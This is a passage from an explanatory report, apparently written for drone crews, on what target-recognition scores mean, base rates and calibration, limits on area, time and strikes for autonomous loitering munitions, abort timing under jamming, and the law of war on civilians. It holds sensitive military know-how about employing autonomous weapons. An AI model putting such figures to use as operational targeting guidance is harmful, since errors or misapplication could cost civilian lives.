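Even when the day's conditions match the test record, the crew still has to work out what the measured rates mean for the vehicles in front of it. The detection rate is the share of real targets that the software marks as targets, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly marks. The base rate, which depends on the place and not the software, is the share of real targets among all the objects the system will see there. The confidence score, such as 0.92, is a number the software attaches to each object it marks.

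Accuracy, the share of all objects that the software labels correctly, cannot replace these numbers. Suppose a system detects 90% of military vehicles and wrongly marks 5% of civilian ones as military, and a road carries 10 military and 190 civilian vehicles. On average, the system labels 9 of the military vehicles and 180.5 of the civilian ones correctly, so its accuracy is 94.75%. A broken system that never marked anything as military would label all 190 civilian vehicles correctly and have an accuracy of 95%.

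High accuracy can also depend on the choice of test images. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network on radar images of ten vehicle types, most of them military, and the network identified 99.1% of the test images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the vehicles, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, and retrained the network. It still scored 73.3%, although guessing would give 10%. On a newer collection of civilian vehicles, a network scored 96.8% on the kinds of scene it had trained on and 22.8% on new kinds.

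Researchers compare detectors using mAP scores, which combine results from many cut-off scores, as Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) point out in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. A fielded system uses one cut-off at a time, so its mAP score doesn't show the operator the error rate at that cut-off.

### How many of the marked vehicles are military

The crew needs to know how likely a marked vehicle is to be a real target. If *D* is the detection rate, *F* the false alarm rate and *B* the base rate, the share of marked objects that are real targets is

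*DB* / (*DB* + *F*(1 − *B*))

The top line counts the real targets that the system marks, and the bottom line counts everything it marks. On the road above, *B* is 10/200, or 0.05, so the share is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0475), or about 49%. The table repeats the calculation for a place with equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, and for bad weather that lowers the detection rate to 60% and raises the false alarm rate to 15%. All the rates are illustrative, and the counts are averages.

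| Vehicles present | Conditions | Military vehicles marked | Civilian vehicles marked | Share of marked vehicles that are military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 military, 10 civilian | Good | 9 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 10 military, 190 civilian | Good | 9 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 10 military, 10 civilian | Bad | 6 | 1.5 | 80% |
| 10 military, 190 civilian | Bad | 6 | 28.5 | 17% |

The first two rows have the same software, camera and weather, and differ only in traffic. A mark is nearly always right in the first row, but in the second it is wrong slightly more often than right.

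The bad-weather rates may understate how well the software performs. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* reports that fog increased missed objects much more than it increased false detections. If the false alarm rate had stayed at 5% while the detection rate fell to 60%, the share on the busy road would be 39% instead of 17%.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calculates how selective a system must be when real targets are rare. The paper concerns tools that American courts use to predict violence by defendants awaiting trial, but the mathematics holds for any classifier, including a person. Selectivity is measured by dividing the detection rate by the false alarm rate, which gives 18 in the good-weather example. At a base rate of 5%, this ratio must reach 19 for marks to be right half the time and 171 for them to be right nine times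 in ten. With a 90% detection rate, a ratio of 171 requires a false alarm rate of about 0.5%, a tenth of the rate in the example.

Crews rarely know the base rate exactly. If a crew knows only that between 5 and 20 of the 200 vehicles are military, the share of marks that are correct in good weather could be anywhere from 32% to 67%. The false alarm rate is uncertain too. If the system marked five of 100 civilian vehicles in testing, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, which puts the share of correct marks on the busy road between roughly 70% and 30%. The testers' non-targets also have to resemble the local ones, because a false alarm rate measured on cars and vans is little guide to the rate for tractors or burnt-out tanks.

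Even when a high share of its marks are correct, the system can still mark a civilian vehicle. In the first row of the table, 95% of marks are correct, but the system has a 40% chance of marking at least one of the ten civilian vehicles (1 − 0.95¹⁰) if its errors are independent. They may not be independent if, for example, all ten vehicles are the same model of van, in which case the system might mark none of them or all of them.

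### What the score measures

Raising the confidence score cut-off removes false alarms, but *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) points out that it typically also makes the software miss more real targets. A crew that changes the cut-off can therefore no longer use the detection and false alarm rates measured at the old one.

People naturally read a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance of being right, which is correct only if the software is calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) defines calibration to mean that predictions with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Testers can check this by collecting all the marks with scores near 0.8 and counting how many were correct.

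The way networks compute scores does not guarantee calibration. In a common design, the network produces a raw output for each of its labels, and a formula converts these outputs into scores that add up to one. Suppose a network's only labels are "truck", "tank" and "car", and its raw outputs for an ambulance are 6, 2 and 1. The formula raises the constant *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each output and divides each result by their total, which gives "truck" a score of about 98%. If the picture gets worse and every output falls by 5, "truck" still scores about 98%, because the formula depends only on the differences between the outputs.

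The 98% therefore means that "truck" fits much better than "tank" or "car", though it may still fit poorly. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) argue in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* that the score ranks the known labels against each other, even when none of them is an adequate match. Some detectors score each label separately, which avoids the forced choice, but those scores need calibration too.

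A calibrated score can also become wrong when only the traffic changes. Suppose makers calibrate the example system where half the vehicles are military, so that it shows 95% beside each marked vehicle. On the road with 190 civilian vehicles, only 49% of the marked vehicles are military, but the display still shows 95%. Someone who knows the new base rate can correct the displayed number. But Pollanen proves that rescaling scores without changing their order does not make the system better at separating targets from non-targets. The corrected display would show 49%, but the system would still mark the same civilian vehicles.

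### The Air Force test of 2021

The best-known military example of a misleading confidence score is an Air Force targeting program that was right only about a quarter of the time once its viewing angle changed. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article that Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) listed on 13 December, quotes Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer: "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". Simpson blamed the training data. The sensor had also changed, and the program had trained on a surface-to-surface missile (HotHardware's retelling wrongly says surface-to-air).

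This is a general's spoken summary, in round numbers. The article does not report the number of images, how the Air Force counted a correct answer, or whether 90% was the average score on the new images. The account shows that an Air Force program once failed in this way, but it is not enough to estimate how often current programs do.

Shaya's 2026 experiments measured the fall in accuracy. Networks trained on images from a single radar angle scored 83% to 89% on new images from that angle. When the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, the network identified 57% of vehicles correctly on average, compared with 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Shaya did not report confidence scores, so the experiments support only Simpson's account of accuracy.

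### Calibration away from the training conditions

Developers can calibrate a finished network by comparing its scores with its results on labelled images and then rescaling the scores. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) does this for a network that detects whether an image contains a vehicle. Its scores were too close to 0 and 1, and rescaling made them less extreme. The paper warns that such a network can lose its calibration if conditions after deployment no longer resemble those in training.

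*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested detectors that locate objects in three dimensions and found that, on corrupted input, rescaling their confidence scores barely improved calibration. Methods that also accounted for how closely the input resembled the training data improved it more.

Confidence scores may not show that conditions have changed. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) uses a scale on which 1 means perfect separation of two groups and 0.5 means guessing. A network that predicts safety from camera images scored 0.944 in familiar conditions, 0.774 on blurred images and 0.676 on dark ones. Measures based on the network's own predictions scored at most 0.543 at telling the altered images from normal ones. A separate anomaly-detection model averaged 0.834, so software can detect such changes, but it needs something other than the confidence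 score.

Scores can also fall in bad conditions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, a detector trained on clear images stopped producing any confident correct detections once the fog reached a moderate level. A crew watching that detector would have had a warning. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* describes scores that are too high and scores that are too low, and adds that these errors can vary with an object's type, size and position in the image, so scores might be too high for trucks and too low for tanks in the same frame.

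Calibration in unfamiliar conditions has improved but remains imperfect. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that larger models with more training data tend to be more accurate and better calibrated in such conditions. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) describes a method that cut one measure of calibration error by 40% on a collection of medical images, without using images from the new conditions. Other methods do use unlabelled images from the new conditions, but *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports that the existing ones calibrate on data from the old conditions and overestimate how accurate the network will be in the new ones. A crew should ask where the makers checked the calibration, as it would for a detection rate.

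### Software that flags unfamiliar input

Developers can also add a program that warns when an image is unlike the training images. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of one such program at US Navy and Air Force laboratories. The researchers trained networks on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types and set the warning program to flag about 1% of familiar images. It flagged every photograph of small everyday objects and every image of random noise.

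It was much less useful on real vehicles. The table shows results for four of the networks on 114 real radar images of two known vehicle types, recorded from a steeper angle than the training images.

| Network | Images flagged as unfamiliar | Vehicles labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 26% |
| B | 89% | 68% |
| C | 82% | 45% |
| D | 96% | 81% |

The network with the most warnings was also the most accurate, and Rainey and colleagues conclude that such warnings cannot replace a measurement of accuracy. However, on 1,345 real images from angles close to those in training, each network was less accurate on flagged images than on unflagged ones. Network A got 52% of the flagged images right and 76% of the others. A warning is therefore a reason to look harder, but a crew that trusted network A whenever there was no warning would still have been wrong about a quarter of the time.

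Unfamiliar objects that resemble a known type are harder to identify as unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on 50 types of aircraft, then showed it 50 types it had never seen. Of the images of unseen types that scored at least 0.9, a standard score cut-off accepted 87% as known aircraft. With an older, weaker network, the figure was 48%. The better network was much better at naming familiar aircraft, but it was more often wrong with high confidence about unfamiliar ones. The method Chen and colleagues propose reduced the 87% to 7%, but it also rejected 70% of the images of known aircraft, compared with 48% for the standard cut-off.

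*Known Meets Unknown* (2025) attributes this difficulty to overlap between the classes, not to a fault in how software estimates uncertainty. If an ambulance and an army truck look nearly the same to the sensor, no processing of that one picture can reliably tell them apart.

Adding training images can make a network worse at identifying the vehicle types left out. When Shaya added images of most vehicle types from a new angle but omitted a few types, the network correctly identified only 9.0% of the omitted vehicles at a 45-degree gap, compared with 22.4% when it had no images of any type from that angle. It misidentified most of the omitted vehicles as types it had been trained on from that angle. A unit whose software update adds many images of enemy vehicles therefore needs to ask whether the update also included local civilian vehicles from the same angles.

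### What a display can show

A display can show the label, the score, the cut-off and whether measured conditions such as light are within the tested range. It can also show that the software has not settled on one label. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) recommends that software unable to separate a bomber from a civilian airliner report that the target may be either, until more evidence arrives. The operator then knows which two possibilities to tell apart, whereas a display of "bomber, 0.62" would omit the airliner.

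Counts would help the operator more than a bare score. Pollanen recommends that courts receive plain-language statements of uncertainty with each risk rating, and a targeting display could give similar statements, such as "in traffic like this, about 49 of every 100 marked vehicles are military". The software cannot produce that sentence unless someone supplies the base rate from reconnaissance or other knowledge of the area. The display should show how old that estimate is.

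No score can show whether the crew may lawfully attack the object, because a correctly labelled military truck may be carrying wounded soldiers. People tend to accept the machine's answer, which makes it more important that the display does not present a label as a final judgment.

### Permitting the mode above a fixed score

A commander might propose letting the operator enable the mode whenever the confidence score is 0.9 or higher. Every crew could apply this rule in seconds, and investigators could check afterwards whether the crew had followed it.

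A higher cut-off can increase the share of selected vehicles that are military. Suppose that in good weather 70% of military vehicles and 1% of civilian ones score at least 0.9. On the illustrative road with 10 military and 190 civilian vehicles, 79% of the vehicles that meet this cut-off would be military, compared with 49% at the original cut-off. However, three of the ten military vehicles would score below 0.9. If the weather changes those rates to 40% and 4%, a crew using the same 0.9 cut-off would find that only 34% of the vehicles that meet it are military.

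Taylor and colleagues tested fixed cut-offs on real road images, aiming for a detector that missed no more than 20% of objects. With a single cut-off for all weather, the detector missed 25% in fog. With one set on clear days, it missed 28% to 36% at night. Lowering the cut-off brought night-time misses back to 20%, but caused 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Separate cut-offs for each kind of weather worked better, but the system has to know the weather to use them, and the team's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog.

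A false alarm rate measured on single photographs can greatly understate the rate for a drone that watches a vehicle continuously and needs only one high score. At 30 frames a second, a vehicle that stays in view for ten seconds receives 300 scores. If each score had an independent 1% chance of wrongly reaching 0.9, the vehicle would reach it at least once about 95% of the time. Consecutive frames look alike, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 1%.

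The rule also does not fit the most autonomous modes. With terminal guidance, the operator can see a score for a particular vehicle before locking on. If the drone will search for its own targets, it has not yet detected any when the operator enables the mode, so the operator has no score to check and the 0.9 becomes a setting inside the weapon.

Any cut-off also implies a judgement about how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. Taylor and colleagues show that if scores are calibrated and someone will accept *λ* false alarms to avoid one miss, the best cut-off is 1/(1 + *λ*). A cut-off of 0.9 corresponds to a *λ* of 1/9, meaning that one false alarm is considered as bad as nine misses. A low cut-off makes sense for a driverless car, because a false alarm may only slow the car while a miss can kill a pedestrian. For a weapon, a false alarm can kill civilians. The number it might kill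 depends on whether the wrongly marked object is an empty wreck or a full bus, but a fixed cut-off does not account for that difference.

The law does not set a number either. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) compares the certainty that states require before an attack. Norway requires that a target be more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and the United States requires a good-faith belief that rests on more than "mere speculation". If "more likely than not" means above 50%, a mark on the busy road, at 49%, would not meet Norway's standard without other evidence. Sari considers the search for a fixed threshold "misconceived", because the certainty needed depends on the military advantage at stake and the risk that a mistaken identification would create.

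Lawyers disagree about how much of this checking a machine may do. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that users must assess every possible strike in advance and cannot delegate decisions about lawfulness to machine processes. Sari argues that when a weapon selects its own targets, the machine must do part of the checking after launch. In the systems Sari analyses, however, people still decide before launch how close a match the weapon needs, so whoever sets the required score must be able to justify it for that area and day.

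A fixed score is easier to defend as a minimum than as sufficient grounds for an attack. A commander can forbid the mode and stop the attack when the score is below 0.9. At 0.9 or above, the crew would still have to confirm that the conditions match the test record, estimate the base rate and check the object by other means before attacking.

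## Limits on where, for how long and at what the weapon may strike

When a drone will find its own targets, the crew cannot check them in advance and may be unable to judge them once the autonomous mode is on. Before enabling the mode, the crew must therefore limit the search area, the active time, the target types and the number of strikes, and choose what the drone will do if it loses its link or its target. A pilot who flies the whole attack by hand needs few of these limits, because the pilot is still watching the scene and can turn away.

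| Limit | Judgement it replaces |
|---|---|
| Search area | Whether this is an acceptable place for a strike |
| Active time | Whether what the crew last saw there is still true |
| Permitted target types | Whether this particular object is worth attacking and lawful to attack |
| Number of strikes | Whether another strike is needed after the last one |
| Action on losing the link | Whether to continue when nobody can watch |
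| Action on losing the target | Whether the object that reappears is the same one |

Limits on area, time and target type are cruder than a pilot's judgement. A pilot who sees a tank stop beside a school can follow it and strike later. A drone in autonomous mode may attack the tank beside the school if tanks are on its target list and the school is inside its search area. The crew therefore has to set the search area from the start so that it excludes the school by a safe margin.

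### Area and time

The search area may be an outline on a map, but a camera near the edge covers ground well beyond it, and a blast can reach past it. A target can also drive out of the area during the drone's approach. The crew therefore needs to know whether the system applies the limit to the drone's position, the target's position at detection or the point of impact. A vehicle at 60 km/h covers 100 metres in a six-second approach, so if the system checks the limit only at detection, an outline that follows the edge of a village does not protect the first row of houses.

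The area limit also depends on navigation. If false satellite signals shift the drone's calculated position by a kilometre, the drone will apply the limit in the wrong place. A short limit on active time is more dependable under jamming, because the drone's timer works without navigation and also limits distance. At a ground speed of 90 km/h, a drone can travel at most 1.5 kilometres in the minute after the mode comes on.

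### Target types and number of strikes

The software compares what its sensor detects with a profile of each permitted type. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, which catalogues 24 such weapons, point out that a profile can only approximate the target the user has in mind. They want states to ban autonomous attacks on people and to limit other targets to objects that are military by nature. An air-defence radar or a tank qualifies. A list of types cannot record whether a truck or a house is a lawful target, because that can change from one day to the next depending on how people are using it.

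Shortening the list of permitted target types helps less than it seems to, because removing trucks from the list does not protect a truck that the software labels as a tank.

A loitering munition can strike only once, so the number of munitions with the mode on limits the number of strikes. Prus, in *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*, relays a software company's account of a test in Florida in January 2026, in which one operator commanded three drones that destroyed three separate targets. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force. If the drones had selected the targets, the chance of at least one mistake would have grown with each strike. If 95% of selections were correct and errors were independent, the chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle would rise from 5% with one strike to 14% with three.

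The first strike also changes the scene. Vehicles scatter, people run to help the wounded, and the attack may already have achieved its purpose. A limit of one strike makes the crew look again before deciding on another.

### When the drone loses its link or its target

If the drone carries on when jamming cuts its link, a supervised mode becomes unsupervised, so a crew that chooses this setting should set every other limit as though nobody will be supervising the drone. If the drone breaks off and flies to a safe point, it never selects a target unsupervised, but the enemy can stop an attack by jamming the link. A compromise is to let the drone finish an attack that a person has already approved but not start another.

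A weapon that loses its target may attack a different one. If the radar that a Harpy is homing on shuts down, the munition can abort the strike and go back to waiting, according to Bode and Watts. This avoids a dive on a place the radar may have left, but the munition may then attack the next radar that transmits, which nobody has considered individually. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the drone software company Scaleout, describes a drone that flies to the target's last known position, searching on the way, and resumes its pursuit when it detects the target again. A vehicle of the right type near the right place may still be a different vehicle, and that risk grows with the time since the target was lost.

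### The last moment to abort

If a bus turns into the road where a drone is about to strike, the crew can stop the attack only when there is enough time before impact for the picture to reach them, for someone to notice the bus and decide to abort, for the command to travel back and for the drone to turn away. The abort limit is the latest moment at which the bus can appear and still leave time for these steps.

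An illustrative drone approaches its target at 90 km/h, or 25 metres a second. The link adds 2.5 seconds of delay in total, the operator needs 2 seconds to react, and the drone needs 1.5 seconds to turn away. The abort limit is therefore 6 seconds before impact, when the drone is 150 metres from the target.

Jamming makes the limit earlier. If it cuts the link over the last 300 metres, the command has to arrive at least 12 seconds before impact. The link delay and the operator's reaction time add 4.5 seconds, so the limit becomes 16.5 seconds before impact. Terminal guidance can also make the limit earlier. If the operator locks on at 500 metres and the drone accepts no commands after that, the limit is at least 20 seconds before impact.

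| Situation | Abort limit before impact | Distance a car at 50 km/h covers in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Link works until impact | 6 seconds | 80 m |
| Jamming over the last 300 m | 16.5 seconds | 230 m |
| No commands accepted after a lock at 500 m | At least 20 seconds | At least 280 m |

In the first row, the crew needs to watch about 80 metres of road on either side of the target. In the last row, it has to be sure of nearly 300 metres, including side streets that may be outside the picture.

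Some terminal-guidance systems let the operator intervene after the lock. Pilots who use Ukraine's VGI-9 can make small corrections while the link holds. Bode and Watts report that the manufacturer of the Harop, a later Israeli loitering munition with a camera, advertises that an operator can abort an attack and try again with the same munition. Both functions are useful only if the link works at the distance of the attack.

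Some systems give the crew a clear last point at which to decide. UAS Vision's *Shield AI and Destinus Demonstrate Autonomous Strike and Teaming Capabilities* describes a test in Segovia in which the operator could update the target during the flight and the final manoeuvre began on the operator's command. A crew with such a system knows which command to withhold if the situation is unclear. A crew that expects jamming can create a similar point by choosing a distance outside the jammer's likely reach and breaking off the attack there if it has doubts.

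### The chance that someone enters the area

After the crew's last look, people may enter the search area. If they arrive independently at an average rate *r*, the chance that at least one enters during a time *t* is

1 − exp(−*rt*)

The term exp(−*rt*) is the chance that nobody arrives. The table uses an illustrative rate of one arrival every 20 minutes, and its last column assumes that a larger area has the same density of arrivals.

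| Active time | Original area | Twice the area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5% | 10% |
| 5 minutes | 22% | 39% |
| 15 minutes | 53% | 78% |

A crew that doubles the area has to halve the time to keep the chance the same. To keep it below 10% in the original area, the crew can leave the mode on for about two minutes.

The density assumption suits a place where people come out of houses and cellars scattered across the area. If everyone walks in from outside, the arrival rate depends on the length of the boundary. Doubling the area without changing its shape lengthens the boundary by only 41%, so the 15-minute figure rises to 65% instead of 78%.

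These figures do not count anyone already inside the area. If there is a 20% chance that the crew has overlooked somebody, the chance that at least one person is in the area at some point during the 15 minutes rises from 53% to 62%. The figures show how quickly it becomes unsafe to assume that the area is empty, but they do not give the chance of a casualty, because a person who enters may stay far from whatever the drone strikes.

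Crews can easily underestimate how often people arrive. Suppose a crew watches a road for an hour and sees nobody. If people arrive every 20 minutes on average, an hour will still pass with no arrivals about 5% of the time, so the empty hour is only weak evidence against that rate. At that rate, there is a 53% chance that someone will arrive in the next 15 minutes.

The crew needs the arrival rate for the hour of the attack, because a daily average can also hide a rush. An average of one arrival every 20 minutes is 72 a day. If all 72 people come during a three-hour market, the chance of an arrival in any 15 minutes of the market is above 99%, and for the rest of the day it is close to zero.

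People do not arrive independently in an evacuation, because families leave together and one departure prompts the next. If people come in groups of ten at the same overall average, a group appears only every 200 minutes on average, and the chance of any arrival in 15 minutes falls to 7%. That lower figure is misleading, because each group that arrives puts ten people at risk. If the evacuation has only just begun, the earlier average is useless, and a crew that sees the first loaded car should expect more.

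### The Swedish test

Amir (2026) reported in September in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone had chosen and bombed a target while relying on a map drawn by people. The test took place in January at a snow-covered range, according to InternetUA's summary of the report, *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026).

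People defined the mission and its limits, and someone pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by but did not intervene. The drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Under the US definition, the drone was working as an autonomous weapon system because its software selected the target.

Scaleout, whose software the drone used, published its own account in February. The company lists three target types (missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles) and describes a ranking that users can configure for each mission. Scaleout is probably describing the same demonstration, but it names a different drone and does not list engineering vehicles, so the exact target list for the reported strike is uncertain.

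The ranking continues during the flight, so the drone can switch to a more valuable target that comes into view. An operator might start a mission because a radar vehicle stands alone in a field, and the drone might then attack a launcher parked beside a farmhouse. Scaleout does not describe the ranking as accounting for people near the target. A crew using such software has to assess every place in the search area where a permitted target could be, even if the crew has one vehicle in mind.

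The test showed that a small drone can search for, choose and attack a target using only its onboard computer. It did not show how the drone behaves when jamming cuts the link, because the connection stayed up throughout, according to InternetUA. The drone would probably have continued without its standby pilot if the link had failed, since its software ran on board.

The test also doesn't measure how well the drone can tell targets from other objects. Scaleout says that heavy fog made detection difficult for its models but gives no detection or false alarm rate, and neither its account nor InternetUA's mentions civilian vehicles or bystanders. If every vehicle on the range was military, the drone could not have hit a civilian one, however poor its recognition was. A more informative trial would put tractors, vans and ambulances among the targets, place some targets just outside the boundary,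 and report how often the drone attacked something it should not have.

### Loitering munitions and old sightings

Most homing missiles search a small area for a short time. A loitering munition can wait much longer, so its operators may launch it without knowing exactly when or where it will strike. According to Bode and Watts, the Switchblade 300 can fly for less than 20 minutes and the Harpy for nine hours. The Harpy's users choose the waiting area and the radar frequencies beforehand. Its designers meant it for targets that a commander knows are in an area but cannot locate exactly. Bode and Watts say it remains unclear whether any military has used the Harpy in its autonomous mode.

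A sighting loses value quickly over such times. In ten minutes, a vehicle moving at 50 km/h can get more than 8 kilometres away, and the area that might contain it is a hundred times larger than after one minute, though roads and terrain will rule out much of it. If one person entered the search area every 20 minutes on average, 27 would be expected to enter during a nine-hour wait, so the crew would have to plan for people being there.

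Some observations stay accurate longer than others. A bridge will be in the same place tomorrow, and a report that a village is empty may hold for some hours, but the position of a moving truck is out of date within a minute or two. The crew should write down when somebody last confirmed each fact it relies on. The fact that will go out of date first should determine how long the autonomous mode stays active.

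A second drone can keep the operator's view of the target area up to date. Nordic Defence Sector's *A dream come true* reports that Sweden is buying a reconnaissance drone, the Astero, to work with a loitering munition, the Raptor 2. The Astero finds and tracks targets and relays what it sees in real time. This helps as long as somebody can still redirect or stop the munition, but if a bus arrives after the abort limit, the operator can't call off the strike.

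The Harop munition flies by itself to a holding area, where it can wait for hours. The operator then directs it to the target area and selects a target from its live video, so the choice can be based on images that are only seconds old.

### Do tight limits remove the military benefit?

A commander might object that these limits defeat the purpose of the weapon. A radar crew may keep its radar off for hours and switch it on for only a few minutes when aircraft approach. A Harpy with an active time of two minutes would almost certainly miss the signal. Bode and Watts, who favour strict rules, acknowledge that a weapon able to wait gives soldiers more time to decide what to strike and, in principle, lets them attack targets that move or appear only briefly.

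However, the limits can be looser where few people come. If one person a day enters an area on average, the chance of an arrival during a two-hour search is about 8%, compared with 53% for a 15-minute search in the earlier example. A long search over open sea or an abandoned stretch of front may be easier to justify than a short one over a village. The limits also depend on the type of target, because a crew can usually vouch for "air-defence radars" over a larger area than for "trucks".

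The munition can also wait with the autonomous targeting mode off. The crew enables the mode for a minute at a time, checks the area between these periods and stops if anyone has entered. Suppose again that someone arrives every 20 minutes on average and that people who enter stay. If the mode runs for 15 minutes without a check, someone will be in the area while it is on for an average of about four and a half minutes. With an accurate check after every minute, the average falls to about 16 seconds. If the area remains empty, the weapon can still search for almost as long, so the crew gives up little of the benefit. This method needs a working link or another drone watching the area, and the crew must be able to switch the mode off.

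Manufacturers argue for using these weapons in towns on the grounds that precise strikes keep civilian casualties to a minimum. Precision helps once the weapon has the right target, since a small warhead that lands accurately can spare the house next door. Bode and Watts reply that crowded streets and changing scenes make it harder to predict what the weapon will encounter and how it will respond.

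The objection is hardest to answer when jamming has cut the link, nobody knows where the target is and civilians are moving through the area. With a short active time, the drone would probably find nothing. With a long one, the crew would be relying on observations that are no longer true. Looser limits would give the drone more time to find a target, but the crew would know no more about who is nearby. The crew would need another way to watch the area, or a weapon that a person steers all the way, such as a fibre-optic drone if the target is within reach of the cable. Without either, the crew should leave the mode off.

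## When civilians may be present

Limits on area and time make it less likely that civilians will come within reach of the weapon. If civilians may still be present, the crew has to apply the law of war to people it can see only partly. When the drone searches for its own targets, the crew may never have seen these people. The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

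### What the treaty requires

Articles 48, 51 and 52 set out the duty of distinction. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A farmhouse can qualify while a mortar crew fires from it and stop qualifying once the crew leaves.

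Enemy fighters have some protection too. Article 41 forbids attacks on those who clearly express an intention to surrender or are too wounded or sick to defend themselves, unless they do something hostile or try to escape.

Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 applies a similar presumption to objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The treaty does not define how much doubt is enough. When the United Kingdom ratified it, it declared that the rule on people applies only if substantial doubt remains after the available information has been assessed, and that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect their own troops. On that reading, a remote chance that a person in a trench is a civilian would not forbid an attack, but an attack would need more than a guess that the person is a soldier.

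Article 51(5)(b) contains the proportionality rule, and Article 57 lists the precautions. People who plan or decide on an attack must verify the target, take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods to minimise civilian harm, and call off an unlawful attack. They must also warn civilians in advance unless circumstances do not permit it. Choosing means and methods includes choosing the mode, so a crew should steer by hand if that is feasible and would achieve the same result with less danger to civilians.

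Ukraine and Russia are both parties to the treaty. The United States, Israel, Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan are among those that have not ratified it, but customary law, which arises from the general practice of states, still binds them to distinction, proportionality and precautions. The rule on doubt is more contested. The US Department of Defense once denied in its law of war manual that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. In July 2023 it revised the manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates otherwise.

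### What a camera can and cannot establish

| Duty | What image recognition can help with | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction, for objects | The type of vehicle and whether it is moving | Who is using it, and for what |
| Distinction, for people | That a person is there, how they are moving, perhaps what they are carrying | Whether they are a fighter, and whether they are surrendering or wounded |
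| Proportionality | The number of visible people and the distance to nearby buildings | Who is indoors, what the attack is worth, and whether the harm would be excessive |
| Precautions | A change in the scene, such as a car driving into the picture | Whether the change makes the attack unlawful, and whether another weapon or time would do less harm |

Software can learn to recognise raised hands or a body lying on the ground, so it could give a useful warning of surrender or injury, but it cannot establish what the posture means. A man lying in a field may be wounded, asleep or aiming a rifle. A badly hurt soldier sitting against a wall may look the same as one who is resting.

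A software count of visible people can miss some of them. The detectors that Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested found about three-quarters of the people in clear images from high altitude. If four people are near a target and the software has a 75% chance of finding each one, it has a 68% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.75⁴, assuming independent errors). If smoke lowers the detection rate to 30%, the software has a 24% chance of missing all four, under the same assumption. Neither calculation includes people indoors, because ordinary and thermal cameras cannot detect people through walls.

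Other software can provide some of the information the camera misses. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool from Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System. The tool searches within a chosen distance of a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and other places where civilians may gather. It always uses the No Strike List, a record of certain civilian facilities around the world, and staff choose any other lists to include. Optional AI can also look for signs of civilians in photos, videos and reports, and a targeting officer then confirms or rejects what it finds.

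These checks can remind a crew that a clinic is behind the trees, but they depend on the lists and search distance people choose. The No Strike List can be out of date, and a search may find nothing only because nobody has recorded the family sheltering in a barn.

### An isolated tank in open ground

A tank is military by nature, so identifying a target as a tank answers most of the question of distinction. The crew still needs to know that it is an enemy tank in working order and that no protected person is within range of the explosion. Destroying a burnt-out hull would bring little or no military advantage and could kill people who are stripping it for scrap.

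Soldiers who climb out of a damaged tank are protected if they surrender or are too badly hurt to fight, but not just because they have left the tank. Medics who come to treat them are also protected.

If the operator can see the tank and enough of the ground around it, terminal guidance is a reasonable choice. To enable a mode that searches for tanks, the operator needs the same confidence about every part of the search area. Signs of surrender, civilians close to the tank, or a treeline near enough to hide civilians should rule out either mode. So should a village in the tank's path if the crew cannot abort late. In the earlier example of a drone that accepts no commands after a lock at 500 metres, the minimum abort limit was 20 seconds. A tank driving at 40 km/h covers about 220 metres in that time.

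### The same tank beside an occupied house

The tank is still a lawful target and the house is still a civilian object, so the decision depends on proportionality and precautions. The crew needs to know roughly how many people are in the house, how well the walls would protect them, what the drone's warhead would do and what the tank is doing there. The crew also has to consider the ammunition in the tank.

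Suppose five people are in the house. The warhead alone would give each of them a 5% chance of being killed. If the tank's ammunition exploded, the chance would be 50%, and the crew expects that to happen in 30% of hits. The expected number of deaths is

5 × (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.925

More than four-fifths of that figure comes from the ammunition. A crew that considered only the drone's small warhead would have estimated 0.25 deaths.

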